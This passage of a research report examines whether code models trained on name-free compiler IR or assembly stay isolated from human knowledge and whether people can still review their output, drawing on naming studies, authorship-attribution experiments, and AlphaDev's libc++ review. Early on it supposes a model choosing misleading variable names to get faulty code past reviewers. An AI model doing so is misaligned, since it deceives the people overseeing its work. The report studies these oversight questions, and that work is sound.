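Avidan and Feitelson expected to confirm that names help readers understand code. They took six methods from popular Java libraries, including Apache Commons and Google's Guava, and asked nine professional developers at one company to explain what each method did. They always hid the method's name. In the control sessions, the developers saw the original variable names. In the other sessions, the developers first saw meaningless letters in place of the variable names, and the researchers then revealed the original names in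 two stages, with up to ten minutes for each stage. They measured how long each developer took to give a correct explanation.

The original names made developers significantly faster on three of the six methods and made no significant difference on the other three. With about four people reading each version, the experiment could detect only large effects, but Avidan and Feitelson attribute the lack of a significant difference to poor or misleading names in those three methods. Avidan's thesis on the same experiment concludes that misleading names were worse than consecutive letters of the alphabet and could lead readers to the wrong answer.

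These were well-known libraries with many users, so bad names probably aren't limited to careless projects. They arise partly because people choose different words for the same thing. In an older study of everyday vocabulary that Avidan and Feitelson cite, two people preferred the same term less than 20% of the time. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) reports similarly high variability in the names of variables and functions, so a name that seems obvious to its author can suggest something else to a reviewer.

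The effect of names on comprehension is therefore an average over good and bad names, which may be why it is hard to measure. *Experimental method for measuring benefits of identifier naming* (2017), a Shape of Code blog post about Avidan's experiment, says everybody agrees that names make a large difference but that measuring it reliably has proved very difficult. Studies of abbreviations also disagree. Several found no significant harm, while others found some.

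Misleading names weaken premise 1 and also bear on the reason for isolation. If the programmer of `may_withdraw` had called its third parameter `total_with_this_withdrawal`, most reviewers would probably have approved the faulty test. A model that has learned what reassures reviewers could choose such names systematically. A generator that writes meaningless names can't deceive reviewers this way, although it gives them less evidence. Avidan and Feitelson studied names that were bad by accident, and deliberately misleading ones might do more harm.

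### People who read code without names for a living

Malware analysts and security researchers regularly work on assembly that has no comments and hardly any names, so names cannot be strictly necessary for understanding a program. But their work is an imperfect guide to whether a competent reviewer could manage without names in the time available.

Reverse engineers can read code without names, but doing so is slow. Ceccato and colleagues think obfuscation delays attackers, and that companies should plan updates around how long the delay is likely to last. They don't claim it keeps a determined attacker out. A reviewer also has to be satisfied that the code does nothing it shouldn't, whereas a security researcher can succeed by finding one serious vulnerability. Reverse engineers tend to write names into the code as they work out what each part does, so they don't seem to want to keep reading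 without them.

Experiments disagree on whether experience makes readers less dependent on names. Lawrie and colleagues found that meaningless names did more harm to people who were less comfortable with the programming languages. Schankin and colleagues found a clear effect of naming only among their more experienced developers. *The effectiveness of source code obfuscation* reports, from two experiments on decompiled Java, that obfuscation can reduce the advantage that skill and experience give an attacker. Perhaps much of an experienced programmer's skill lies in using names well, so it helps less when the names are gone. But none of these experiments was designed to test professional reverse engineers, who have practised working without them.

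### Whether AI reviewers escape the dependence

Tests so far suggest that language models, like people, depend on names, sometimes where there is no need to. Having another AI system review the code may therefore not solve the problem, even though a model doesn't get tired and could in principle track every numbered variable through a long function.

In *When Names Disappear* (2025), removing names from programs made models much worse at summarising them, and also much worse at predicting their output on both sets of programs tested. Worse summaries were expected, because summarising a program requires inferring what it is for. Predicting output only requires following the instructions, and `a + b` gives the same result as `price + tax`, so removing names should have had little effect. The models had apparently been inferring familiar behaviour from familiar names.

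In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested models on programs with changed names. They kept each program's syntax tree the same and replaced its names first with similar words, then with placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, and finally with names from an unrelated program. Performance generally fell with each step, on tasks including matching code to descriptions, summarising it and completing it. When the names came from an unrelated program, the models often described that program instead of the one they were given. Neither special prompts nor further training removed the problem.

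Names mattered less when Shen and colleagues asked for the type of a variable and the surrounding code was enough to determine it. Similarly, readers in the human experiments could find syntax errors without relying on names, because the answer was in the code itself. But the poorer predictions of program output in *When Names Disappear* suggest that models may not always use such evidence when it is available.

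These findings are about old models. The larger models that Shen and colleagues tested were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, none newer than mid-2024, although the paper appeared in September 2026. Jiang and colleagues' tests on compiler IR also used an old model, GPT-4. Coding models have changed so much since then that none of these scores can be used to predict how a current model would perform. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of today's frontier models on nameless source code or on binaries stripped of their symbols, so whether they still rely on names in this way is unknown.

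A reviewer can recognize some defects, such as the missing addition in `may_withdraw`, only by knowing what the code is meant to do. Even a better AI model would need the names, the comments or a separate specification for this, as much as a person does.

### How much reading ordinary review involves

All of this compares name-free code with code that somebody reads attentively, but in practice colleagues approve a lot of code without leaving any sign that they studied it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the shared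 code.

The company reached its target after ten months, but its reviewers could not keep up. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. AI review tools took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%.

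He and colleagues call a review substantive if the reviewer wrote at least one comment. Substantive reviews by people also fell, from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. A typical reviewer commented on roughly three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving more of them without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but the records don't separate these from approvals given after a glance.

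The company's software did not obviously get worse. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures are coarse and can miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI and gave its developers unlimited access to the tools.

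Even before the target, fewer than half of the changes at this company drew a written comment from a human reviewer. Developers whose review practice is similar would therefore lose less review than they might expect by adopting a generator of unreadable code. But the same figures also give a reason not to adopt one, because reviewers at this company scrutinized changes less when they were short of time, and code without names takes longer to understand. If a readable change is approved too quickly and later causes trouble, an engineer who knows what the program should do can still go back and study it properly, which is much harder when the code never had names or comments.

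## How much human trace survives in compiler IR and assembly

Developers who accept slower review for the sake of isolation need training data from which the model learns little about people. Removing names and comments, as premise 2 describes, may not be enough, because the remaining code may still contain information about people.

### Authorship style and references to human affairs

The human trace in code comes from authorship style, such as a preference for `while` loops over `for` loops, and from what the program is about. Banking software, for example, contains messages to customers and rules for rounding money, no matter who wrote it.

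Text is the most explicit trace of this kind. A cash machine program that used `may_withdraw` might display "You have reached your daily limit. Please contact your branch." The compiler has to keep this message because the program displays it, and stripping the symbols doesn't remove it. Developers could replace all such messages with placeholders before training, but then the model wouldn't learn to write messages. Names of library functions often survive too, and a call to `localtime` shows that a program deals with local time.

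Some rules reveal human affairs without using any words:

```c
int f(int a) {
    return a % 4 == 0 && (a % 100 != 0 || a % 400 == 0);
}
```

Most programmers would recognise the leap-year rule. Canonicalization has to keep the rule, just as it keeps a payroll program's calculations, but it can make the rule harder to spot. For example, compilers often replace division by 100 with a faster multiplication by 1,374,389,535 and a shift. Few reviewers would know that number, but a model could learn from many examples that these operations are equivalent to dividing by 100.

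Such a model might learn the pattern of leap years without connecting it to years. Messages to customers are strings of plain English, and enough of them would teach a model some of the language. Strings are therefore probably a bigger threat to isolation than calendar or currency rules, although this is conjecture. The experiments on surviving human trace measure authorship style, which is easier to test because researchers can check who wrote each program.

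### Recognising the author of a compiled program

*When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a classifier could identify programmers from executable files. It used C++ solutions from Google Code Jam, a contest where everyone solves the same problems, so differences between solutions to a problem come mostly from the programmers. The main experiment used nine solutions from each of 100 programmers. The classifier was trained on solutions to eight problems and then had to identify who wrote each solution to the ninth.

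The researchers converted each executable to assembly with two disassemblers, and to C-like code and a syntax tree with the Hex-Rays decompiler. This gave them about 705,000 possible features, such as the frequency of a particular pair of instructions, and they kept the 53 most informative. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then identified the right author among 100 programmers 96% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. Accuracy was 83% with 600 programmers, and 65% with 50 programmers on noisier code from GitHub.

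Ali, Bilgis and colleagues repeated the main experiment in *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?* (2025) and got much lower figures. They used the original software but had to choose their own contest entries because the first team had withheld its dataset for privacy reasons.

| Programs | Caliskan and colleagues | Ali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised, symbols kept, 20 authors | 99% | 82% |
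| Unoptimised, symbols kept, 100 authors | 96% | 63% |
| Optimised at level 3, symbols kept | 89% (100 authors) | 80% (20 authors) |
| Unoptimised, symbols stripped | 72% (100 authors) | 58% (20 authors) |
| Obfuscated | 88% (100 authors) | Not tested |

Different contest entries may explain part of the gap, since accuracy in the replication ranged from 70% to 89% across sets of 20 authors. But Ali and colleagues also found a flaw in the method. One of the disassemblers, ndisasm, treats every byte of a file as an instruction, including text and symbol tables. Of the 33 influential ndisasm features they examined, 29 came from such data. Six of these reflected the name of the source file, which the compiler embeds in the executable. Some file names contained the contestant's user name, as in `58808576_timics23.cpp`, so the author's identity was among the classifier's inputs.

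When Ali and colleagues restricted ndisasm to the code itself, accuracy in attributing programs to 20 authors fell from 82% to 68%, and to 54% for programs optimised at level 3. Guessing would give 5%, so some style probably survives in the instructions. However, the other tools still had access to symbols, and the researchers tested stripping separately. A carefully prepared training set would combine stripping, optimisation and the removal of stray data, so it might contain less authorship style than the programs in any of these tests.

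### Why structure survives

Compilers preserve many of the choices a programmer makes. *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (Horlboge, Quiring et al., 2022) shows four C programs that find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder, another subtracts the smaller number from the larger, a third uses the floating-point library function `fmodl`, and the last calls itself. A compiler doesn't normally recognise that these do the same job, so it translates each algorithm more or less as written. The subtracting version compiles to subtractions and comparisons, while the floating-point version still contains the call to `fmodl`. A programmer who habitually uses that function leaves the same call in many compiled programs.

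The order of operations can survive for a similar reason. If a program writes to a file before checking its input, the compiler generally can't swap the two steps without changing what the program does. Caliskan and colleagues found that file operations and the way programmers initialised variables were among the most distinctive features.

Optimization removes some structure. Ali and colleagues reproduce an example in which a function loops three times and treats even and odd counts differently. The compiler copies the function into the place that calls it, unrolls the loop and evaluates the even-or-odd tests at compile time. Only three steps remain: subtract 1, add 4, subtract 1. The loop and the tests are gone, along with any of the programmer's habits they showed. Compilers can simplify this far only when the relevant values are available at compile time, and in most programs many values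 depend on the input.

These experiments used finished executables, but they also say something about compiler IR. A compiler makes machine code from IR, so any style in the instructions must have been in the IR first. If A is the author and I is mutual information, then for a fixed compiler

I(A; assembly) ≤ I(A; IR) ≤ I(A; source).

A compiler's IR carries at least as much authorship information as the assembly generated from it, but this doesn't show how easily a model could extract that information.

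### Results outside programming contests

Unlike most software, contest entries are short and have a single author, and all contestants solve the same tasks. *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms* (2026) points out that nearly all the impressive deep-learning results for source code are based on Google Code Jam, and concludes that attribution does not generalize to student coursework.

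*On the Feasibility of Malware Authorship Attribution* (Alrabaee, Shirani and colleagues, 2017) tested three systems that identify programmers from compiled code, including the one by Caliskan and colleagues. That system's accuracy fell to about 20% with more than 700 authors. In a separate test with 50 authors, flattening the control flow, which hides the order in which blocks of code run, reduced its accuracy from 79% to 24%. Caliskan and colleagues reported 88% with the same kind of obfuscation, but they trained their classifier on obfuscated programs, which may account for much of the difference.

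Malware is even harder to attribute, partly because usually nobody can confirm who wrote it. Alrabaee and colleagues assumed that variants of the same malware came from the same author or group. They found that the systems often identified authors by what a program did, or by code the compiler had added, instead of by style. *Identifying Authorship Style in Malicious Binaries* (Gray, Sgandurra and Cavallaro, 2021) found no agreement among researchers on what counts as style. Every system it reviewed was designed for cases where the true author is on a known list.

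An investigator who wants to name an author has to separate style from function. Finding that a classifier relied on function rather than style is less reassuring for isolation, because a program's function can also reveal human affairs. For example, a classifier that recognises banking software has detected a human trace, even if it hasn't identified anyone.

### Why anonymizing source code is hard

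Fooling a classifier does not necessarily make an author anonymous. In an example from Horlboge and colleagues, a classifier gives the true author a confidence of 0.6, another programmer 0.7 and two others 0.1 each. It picks the wrong person, but the true author is still an obvious suspect. If all four had 0.25, the classifier could not distinguish the true author from the others. A guarantee of anonymity would have to hold for every possible classifier, including ones nobody has built yet.

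Horlboge and colleagues prove that no general method can rewrite every program so that it keeps its behaviour but no classifier can identify its author. Suppose a method Y could do this. If two people wrote programs that behave identically, Y would have to produce the same output for both, because a classifier could use any difference to tell the authors apart. Programs that behave differently would still produce different outputs, because Y preserves behaviour. Comparing Y's outputs would then determine whether any two programs are equivalent, which is impossible in general. For the same reason, no real canonicalizer can be ideal.

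The proof does not show that every program must retain its author's style, and a practical method might hide most authors well enough.

To test practical methods, the researchers removed the comments and individual layout from C programs by 30 Google Code Jam contestants. Two existing classifiers still identified 69% and 75% of the contestants. A normalizer with 13 rules then replaced names, reduced the variety of data types and simplified control structures, much as a canonicalizer would. This lowered accuracy to 20% and 15%.

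But those classifiers had not been trained on normalized code. When Horlboge and colleagues trained them on both original and normalized programs, each reached about 53% accuracy on a test set that also contained both. If they did as well on the originals as before, their accuracy on the normalized half would be roughly 38% and 30%, compared with about 3% for guessing.

They also tried Tigress, an obfuscator that rewrites programs much more drastically. Accuracy fell to chance, then rose to 25% and 12% after retraining. Tigress had hidden the text of strings, but the code that generated them still revealed their number and length. Included libraries and the pattern of function calls were also clues. The researchers reduced accuracy to 7% and 6% by finding and removing such clues one at a time, which they could do because they had the classifiers to test against. Developers preparing training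 data could run similar tests, but they cannot know in advance which clues a much larger model will use.

### What attribution can't show about isolation

Picking one author out of 600 takes about 9 bits of information, since log₂ 600 ≈ 9.2. Those bits might encode a preference for `long` over `int` and for a particular library, without encoding anything about what people want or how to persuade them. A model could therefore learn every author's habits while learning very little about psychology.

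Coding models are also not normally trained to identify authors. They may still learn style, because a programmer's habits at the start of a file help predict the rest. None of these experiments tested what else a model learns along with the style.

Even if authors can't be identified from their code, a model may still have learned about people from it. Attribution relies on differences between programmers, so it can't detect what they have in common. For example, many programs check for mistyped input and ask for confirmation before deleting a file. Those checks suggest that users make mistakes and change their minds, but they are too common to identify anyone, so thousands of them could remain in a training set that hides every author.

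Kumar and Garrabrant worried about systems that learn what people approve of. Facts about people in general matter more to that concern than how one programmer prefers to write loops. A better test of isolation would train a model on canonicalized code and then examine what it had learned about people.

### Whether readability falls faster than human trace

The evidence suggests that replacing names makes code harder to understand without fully removing authorship style. In an experiment by Lawrie and colleagues, single-letter names made readers' explanations of code clearly worse. Horlboge and colleagues built a normalizer that also replaced names, yet their retrained classifiers probably still recognised about a third of the authors. This comparison is rough because the studies used different programs and measures.

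Tigress, a more extreme case, produced output so hard to understand that Horlboge and colleagues could not interpret the passages their analysis highlighted and had to find another way to locate the remaining clues. One classifier still identified the correct author a quarter of the time.

A classifier can use patterns that no reader would notice. Caliskan and colleagues report that Hex-Rays typically turns 70 lines of source code into about 900 lines of decompiled code. That much code would exhaust a reviewer, but it still contained much of the author's style. Its style features had an average similarity of only 0.35 to those of the original, where 1 means identical, but the predictions of a model trained to recover the original features from the decompiled ones averaged 0.81. The executables still had their symbols, which probably helped.

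The name `taken_today` helps a reviewer because it refers to something people do, so replacing it removes a reference to human affairs and makes the code harder to read. Compiling the renamed source to IR or assembly makes it harder still to follow but leaves other such references, including the strings and the leap-year rule, in place. Readability should fall faster than this kind of human trace during compilation. This follows from how compilers work, but the attribution experiments did not measure it.

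Developers who compile renamed source to IR or assembly therefore remove mainly authorship style, which is probably the less important kind of human trace for isolation. To reduce references to human affairs, they would do better to deal with the strings and choose carefully which programs to include. Neither step requires reviewers to read assembly.

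## Code from systems that work in assembly or compiler IR, and how people reviewed it

According to premises 2 and 3, a model trained on canonicalized code will write code without human conventions, and reviewers will be unable to check it directly. Several AI systems built for other purposes write assembly or compiler IR, and they give some idea of whether this is true. The most useful example is DeepMind's AlphaDev, which learned to write assembly without seeing any human text or code. Programmers outside the project later reviewed a version of its work for a widely used library.

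### How AlphaDev learned to write assembly

In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) tried to speed up very short sorting routines. Sorting libraries usually break a long list into small pieces, so they run the routines for three, four or five numbers over and over.

The researchers turned writing such a routine into a single-player game. The player starts with an empty program and adds one assembly instruction per move. After each move, the game runs the unfinished program on test inputs and shows the player the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory. It also gives a reward based on speed and how close the outputs are to properly sorted ones. In programs without jumps, fewer instructions mean less running time, so the researchers penalised length. For programs with jumps, they measured running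 time on real machines.

AlphaDev plays this game with an extended version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that mastered Go and chess. A neural network suggests promising instructions and estimates how good the finished program will be. A search procedure explores the suggestions, and the network then trains on the finished games.

The researchers supplied the instruction set, the tests and a few rules. Some rules excluded illegal instructions, and others removed choices that make no difference, for example by requiring AlphaDev to use registers in numerical order. Removing those choices is a kind of canonicalization, applied to the programs AlphaDev could write instead of to training data.

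AlphaDev is therefore about as isolated as a program-writing system can be. It also has the drawback that Kumar and Garrabrant expected of isolated systems, which is that somebody has to specify every task completely. This is easy for sorting, where the output must contain the same numbers as the input in ascending order. It would be much harder for a bank's withdrawal rules, and AlphaDev can't read a description of them.

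| Routine | Instructions in AlphaDev's version | Instructions in the best human version |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts exactly 3 numbers | 17 | 18 |
| Sorts exactly 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Sorts exactly 5 | 42 | 46 |
| Sorts up to 3 | 21 | 33 |
| Sorts up to 4 | 37 | 66 |
| Sorts up to 5 | 63 | 115 |

### The instruction that AlphaDev saved

The human version for three numbers is a sorting network, a fixed series of comparators. Each comparator compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if the larger comes first. This network compares the second and third positions, then the first and third, then the first and second.

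Call the numbers A, B and C after the first comparator has done its work, so that B ≤ C. The next comparator leaves min(A, C) in the first position and max(A, C) in the third. The last one compares min(A, C) with B, and the final contents are:

- first position: min(A, B, C)
- second position: max(min(A, C), B)
- third position: max(A, C)

AlphaDev's routine puts min(A, B) in the first position and leaves the other two results as they were. This is correct because B ≤ C means that min(B, C) = B, and so

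min(A, B, C) = min(A, min(B, C)) = min(A, B).

Mankowitz and colleagues call this the AlphaDev swap move, and it saves one instruction. It works only because the first comparator has already ensured that B ≤ C. Without that guarantee, the inputs could be A = 5, B = 9 and C = 2, where min(A, B) is 5 but the smallest number is 2.

Nothing in the assembly marks this dependence. The routine ends with a few comparisons and conditional moves, and a reader has to realise that they work only because of something the routine did earlier. AlphaDev took another shortcut in routines for eight numbers, replacing max(B, min(A, C, D)) with max(B, min(A, C)). This is safe if D is at least min(A, C), which a reader has to establish from the rest of the network.

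Still, the researchers worked out why both shortcuts are correct, even without names or comments. Specialists who know what a routine is for can evidently review seventeen instructions of assembly, so premise 3 doesn't hold for every program.

Reviewers could also check the routine without understanding it. A routine that only compares and copies three numbers behaves the same way for any two inputs whose numbers are in the same relative order. There are only 13 possible orders: six in which all the numbers differ, six in which two are equal, and one in which all three are equal. If the routine correctly sorts one example of each, it sorts any three numbers. The reviewer would then only have to check that it touches no other memory, which is easy in a program this short.

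### The review at libc++

AlphaDev's sorting routines for three, four and five numbers went into libc++, the LLVM project's version of the C++ standard library. Libc++'s maintainers did not have to read assembly because the DeepMind team, acting as the lifter in this report's terms, had first rewritten the routines in C++. For five numbers, the team started from a 43-instruction version instead of the shortest, which has 42, because the longer one led to more efficient C++.

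Marco Gelmi of DeepMind posted the C++ code on 24 January 2022 as proposed change D118029, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*. "Branchless" means that the code chooses between values without jumping. He disclosed that reinforcement learning had generated the functions, and he reported faster sorting on Intel, AMD and ARM processors. His description did not mention the swap move.

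Two reviewers replied on 26 January. Klauser (2022) asked about poor benchmark results for lists of four numbers and asked why the change covered only integers. He added that he had not yet looked at the logic very closely. O'Dwyer (2022) commented on how the functions called one another and said he had "just glanced briefly" at the code.

On 10 February O'Dwyer returned with a more detailed objection. Both new helper functions made unnecessary copies of the comparator, which is code that C++ programmers can give a sorting function to decide which of two items comes first. An existing test should have caught this, so he asked Gelmi to find out why it hadn't and to add a regression test.

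Other questions concerned performance and naming. Gelmi explained that the benchmark for four numbers repeated the same ordering, so the processor learned to predict the jumps, which made them unusually fast. Dionne (2022) asked for measurements to justify the `inline` keyword, which Gelmi wanted to keep for speed. Dionne also objected to the name `__sort5_internal` and suggested `__sort5_maybe_branchless`, because that at least "explains what it does".

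Klauser had approved the change for his part on 2 February and asked Dionne to consider whether the new functions should become part of the library's binary interface. On 21 February O'Dwyer proposed putting the change on hold, partly because he disliked how much it altered an existing test. A month later Dionne was still trying to understand "all the implications of this change", given the importance of the sorting function.

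Gelmi then limited the new code to simple comparators and added tests. Dionne accepted this more conservative version on 6 April, calling it "a no-brainer", and Klauser merged it two days later. LLVM's commit message credits Dionne and Klauser as reviewers and lists O'Dwyer only as a subscriber.

Nobody asks in these messages why min(A, B) can replace min(A, B, C). The reviewers may have worked it out without writing about it, and Dionne's message in March suggests that he studied the change fairly carefully. But the recorded discussion is mostly about names, comparator handling and the library's conventions, which came up only because the code was in C++. If Gelmi had submitted seventeen lines of assembly, the reviewers would have had little of this to discuss, though it isn't clear that they would have spent the time on the algorithm instead.

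One of the new tests that Dionne welcomed checks that each sorted list is in order and contains the same values as before sorting. The second check matters for the swap move. If somebody later removed the first comparator from the three-number routine, the input (9, 9, 2) would become (9, 9, 9), which has lost the 2 but would still pass a test that only checked the order.

### A precondition that only the comment makes explicit

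In C++ the swap move is part of a helper function called `__partially_sorted_swap`. Stripped of its C++ machinery, the function in LLVM's current source does the following to three numbers x, y and z:

```c
r1 = z < x;
t  = r1 ? z : x;
z  = r1 ? x : z;
r2 = t < y;
x  = r2 ? x : y;
y  = r2 ? y : t;
```

The expression `r1 ? z : x` means z if `r1` is true and x otherwise. After the third line, `t` holds the smaller of x and z, and z holds the larger. The fifth line contains the swap move, which chooses between the original x and y instead of between `t` and y, as an ordinary comparator would.

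A comment above the function explains that it puts all three numbers in order "under the assumption that" the last two are already ordered. Two inputs show why this matters:

| Step | Input (5, 2, 9) | Input (5, 9, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Is z less than x? | No | Yes |
| `t` becomes | 5 | 2 |
| z becomes | 9 | 5 |
| Is `t` less than y? | No | Yes |
| x becomes | 2 | 5 |
| y becomes | 5 | 9 |
| Result | (2, 5, 9) | (5, 9, 5) |

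The first input meets the condition, since 2 ≤ 9, and the function sorts it. The second doesn't, so the result is out of order and is missing the 2. The complete three-number routine handles (5, 9, 2) correctly because it orders the last two numbers before calling the helper, which then receives (5, 2, 9).

The comment makes the rest of the file much easier to review. The routine for five numbers calls the helper three times, and with the comment in mind, a reviewer knows what to check at each call:

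1. Order positions 1 and 2.
2. Order positions 4 and 5.
3. Call the helper on positions 3, 4 and 5. Step 2 has ordered the last two.
4. Order positions 2 and 5.
5. Call the helper on positions 1, 3 and 4. Step 3 left positions 3 and 4 in order, and step 4 didn't touch them.
6. Call the helper on positions 2, 3 and 4. Step 5 left positions 3 and 4 in order.

Without the comment, a reviewer could still find the condition, but only if they suspected there was one. The function's name is a hint, but it doesn't specify which numbers must be in order. People chose the name and wrote the comment, neither of which was in AlphaDev's output.

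A less reliable comment in the same file, directly above the new three-number routine, describes the sort as "stable", meaning that equal items keep their original order. The new routine exchanges equal items. The comment probably belongs to the older version of the routine, which comes next in the file. The mismatch does no harm here because equal integers are indistinguishable and C++'s ordinary sort function isn't guaranteed to be stable.

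### What happened to the code afterwards

Once the routines were in C++, other people could work on them. In March 2024, Ashouri's *Refactor `__cond_swap` and `__partially_sorted_swap`* proposed rewriting both helpers to exchange items only when necessary. He reported that this also made the compiled three-number routine one instruction shorter. Klauser asked what the change improved, since he saw little value in stability for identical objects. The current source does not contain Ashouri's version.

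His rewritten helper still needs the last two numbers to be in order. Given (5, 9, 2), it returns (5, 2, 5), losing the 9 instead of the 2. A reviewer could easily miss this, because the new code looks quite different and Ashouri's summary doesn't mention the condition.

Klauser reorganised the sorting code in August 2024, in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*. The developers reverted that change when it made sorting slower, and Dionne approved a second attempt in October. This ordinary maintenance would have been much harder if the library had contained only AlphaDev's assembly.

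In the title of his 2023 paper, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, Cassio Neri claims to have beaten AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers. Mankowitz and colleagues had reported a brute-force proof that no such routine could have fewer than 17 instructions. The two claims don't necessarily conflict, because the proof presumably covered only the instructions and kinds of program that AlphaDev's game allowed, and a person can try others.

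In the libc++ case, the C++ version replaced the assembly, and the compiler now generates new machine code from it. Klauser remarked during the review that he saw no way to force the compiler to use the instructions the routine was designed around. The replacement makes this case favourable to lifting, because any mistake in the translation would have been in the code under review, where reviewers and tests had a chance to catch it. If developers instead kept running the assembly and used the C++ only to help them read it, a mistranslation could hide a fault in the program that runs.

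### Meta's LLM Compiler

AlphaDev searches for one short program at a time. Language models trained on compiled code are more like the generator in the six premises, because a single model can handle many programs.

*Meta Large Language Model Compiler* (Cummins, Seeker et al., 2024) describes LLM Compiler, a model Meta released that year. It is now well behind newer models, but it remains informative because it was trained on so much compiled code. The developers started with Code Llama, Meta's earlier coding model, and trained it further on 401 billion tokens, mostly LLVM IR and assembly that they had compiled from public source code. They used another 145 billion tokens, again mostly compiled code, to train it to imitate the compiler's optimisations. They made versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and trained both on two practical tasks.

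One task was to make programs smaller. LLVM has many passes, each of which transforms a program in a particular way, and the result depends on which passes run and in what order. The model reads a program's IR and writes a list of passes, which the compiler then applies. On 2,398 test files, the 13-billion-parameter version made programs an average of 4.88% smaller than LLVM's own setting for reducing size did.

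Nobody has to review code written by the model in this arrangement, because the model contributes only the list. But a list can still break a program. While preparing the training data, Cummins and colleagues tried 1.7 million lists on 164 small C++ programs with built-in tests, and nearly 10% caused errors. They ran the same tests on the model's lists and used the standard setting whenever a list failed.

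The other task was disassembly, which here means translating assembly back into LLVM IR. Cummins and colleagues checked the model's IR by compiling it to assembly and comparing the result with the original assembly. If the two match character for character, the IR is correct, but it may also be correct when they differ, because different assembly code can do the same thing.

Of 2,015 test programs, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLM Compiler produced IR that compiled for 905, or about 45%. The round trip was exact for about 14%. GPT-4 Turbo produced IR that compiled for 127 programs, and none made an exact round trip. For roughly a third of the programs, LLM Compiler's IR compiled, but the round-trip check could not show whether it was correct. A person or another tool would have had to compare it with the assembly.

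### IRIS-14B

*LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation* reports similar difficulties with IRIS-14B, which translates GCC's IR into LLVM's. Its developers started from Qwen3-14B, a general language model, and trained it on 1.4 billion tokens of paired IR. Most of the pairs came from about 310,000 C files on GitHub, and another 13,049 from functions in GNU utilities.

They tested it on 1,764 functions from real projects, averaging 20 lines of C, and on 1,192 solutions to programming contests, averaging 57 lines. For each translation, they checked whether LLVM could compile it and whether the resulting program gave the right outputs for a set of inputs.

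| Model | Real functions: compiles | Real functions: passes tests | Contest programs: compiles | Contest programs: passes tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS-14B | 87% | 79% | 73% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 73% | 23% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B, before the extra training | 42% | 32% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| LLM Compiler, 13-billion version | 62% | 23% | 81% | 0.45% |

The general models in this comparison were open models from 2025, so their scores say little about today's strongest systems.

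On the contest programs, LLM Compiler's IR compiled more often than IRIS-14B's, but almost none of it worked. Its developers had trained it on other tasks, so this wasn't a fair test of its quality. But the result does show that it would be a mistake to approve low-level code just because the tools accept it. IRIS-14B had a milder version of the same problem, with about one in seven of its contest translations that compiled failing a test.

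Passing the tests doesn't prove a translation correct either. The developers did not attempt formal proofs of equivalence, because GCC's representation has no formal specification and LLVM's lacks complete formal semantics. They could, however, compare the translations' behaviour with that of the original programs. When a generator writes a new program, there is no original, so someone has to decide what the right outputs are.

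### Names in the output, and models trained on IR alone

Neither language model properly tests Premise 2, which is about the output of a model whose training data has no names. IRIS-14B's training pairs came straight from the compilers, which kept function names. In one trial, its developers gave it a C++ program with two functions called `f` that differ only in the input they accept. LLVM normally gives such functions different coded names. IRIS-14B, trained only on C, called both `A::f`, as GCC's representation does, and the names collided. A model trained on IR will evidently reproduce human names if the IR still contains them.

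We also can't learn much about isolation from these models, because both began as ordinary language models. Cummins and colleagues mixed some natural language into every stage of training so that LLM Compiler would keep its earlier abilities. It largely kept them, so training an existing model on a huge amount of compiled code is not a way to make it forget what it learned from people. The 13-billion-parameter version solved 36% of a set of Python problems described in English before the additional training, 34% after the first 401 billion tokens, and 26% after all the stages.

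A real test would be to train a model on IR from the start, and there is enough data to try it. Cummins and colleagues mention ComPile, a 2.4-terabyte collection of unoptimised LLVM IR, which is several times the 432 gigabytes of IR in their own first stage. They also mention a 2022 project that trained a network on LLVM IR to find weaknesses in programs, though that network only classifies code and doesn't write it.

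The closest these projects came to an IR-only generator was a side experiment with LLM Compiler. To find out which stages of training mattered, Cummins and colleagues trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model with stages left out, including at least one that did not start from Code Llama. When trained only to choose compiler passes, that version reduced program size by 4.79%, compared with 4.94% for a version that did start from Code Llama. On disassembly, what appears to be the corresponding version produced IR that compiled for only 8.8% of programs, compared with 39% when training started from Code Llama.

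This may mean that a model without human text can choose passes well but struggles to write code. But Code Llama also had far more training of every kind, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of human text from that of extra training. An IR-only model with an equally large training set might do much better. These runs also used IR compiled from ordinary programs, which would have contained human messages and perhaps names, so even they weren't fully isolated from human text.

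The AlphaDev paper makes a related comparison with a simpler method, which makes random changes to a program and usually keeps the ones that help. Starting from nothing, this method never found the best routines for three, four or five numbers. It matched AlphaDev when it started from a nearly optimal human program, which AlphaDev did not need.

### Small routines and large programs

AlphaDev's routines were easy to check largely because they were small. Testing a routine that sorts three numbers takes only 13 orderings. A routine for eight numbers needs 545,835, which a computer can still test quickly. Checking whether a shorter program exists becomes impractical much sooner. For three numbers, the researchers' proof had to cover roughly 10³² possible programs and took more than three days, and they considered the same approach infeasible for four.

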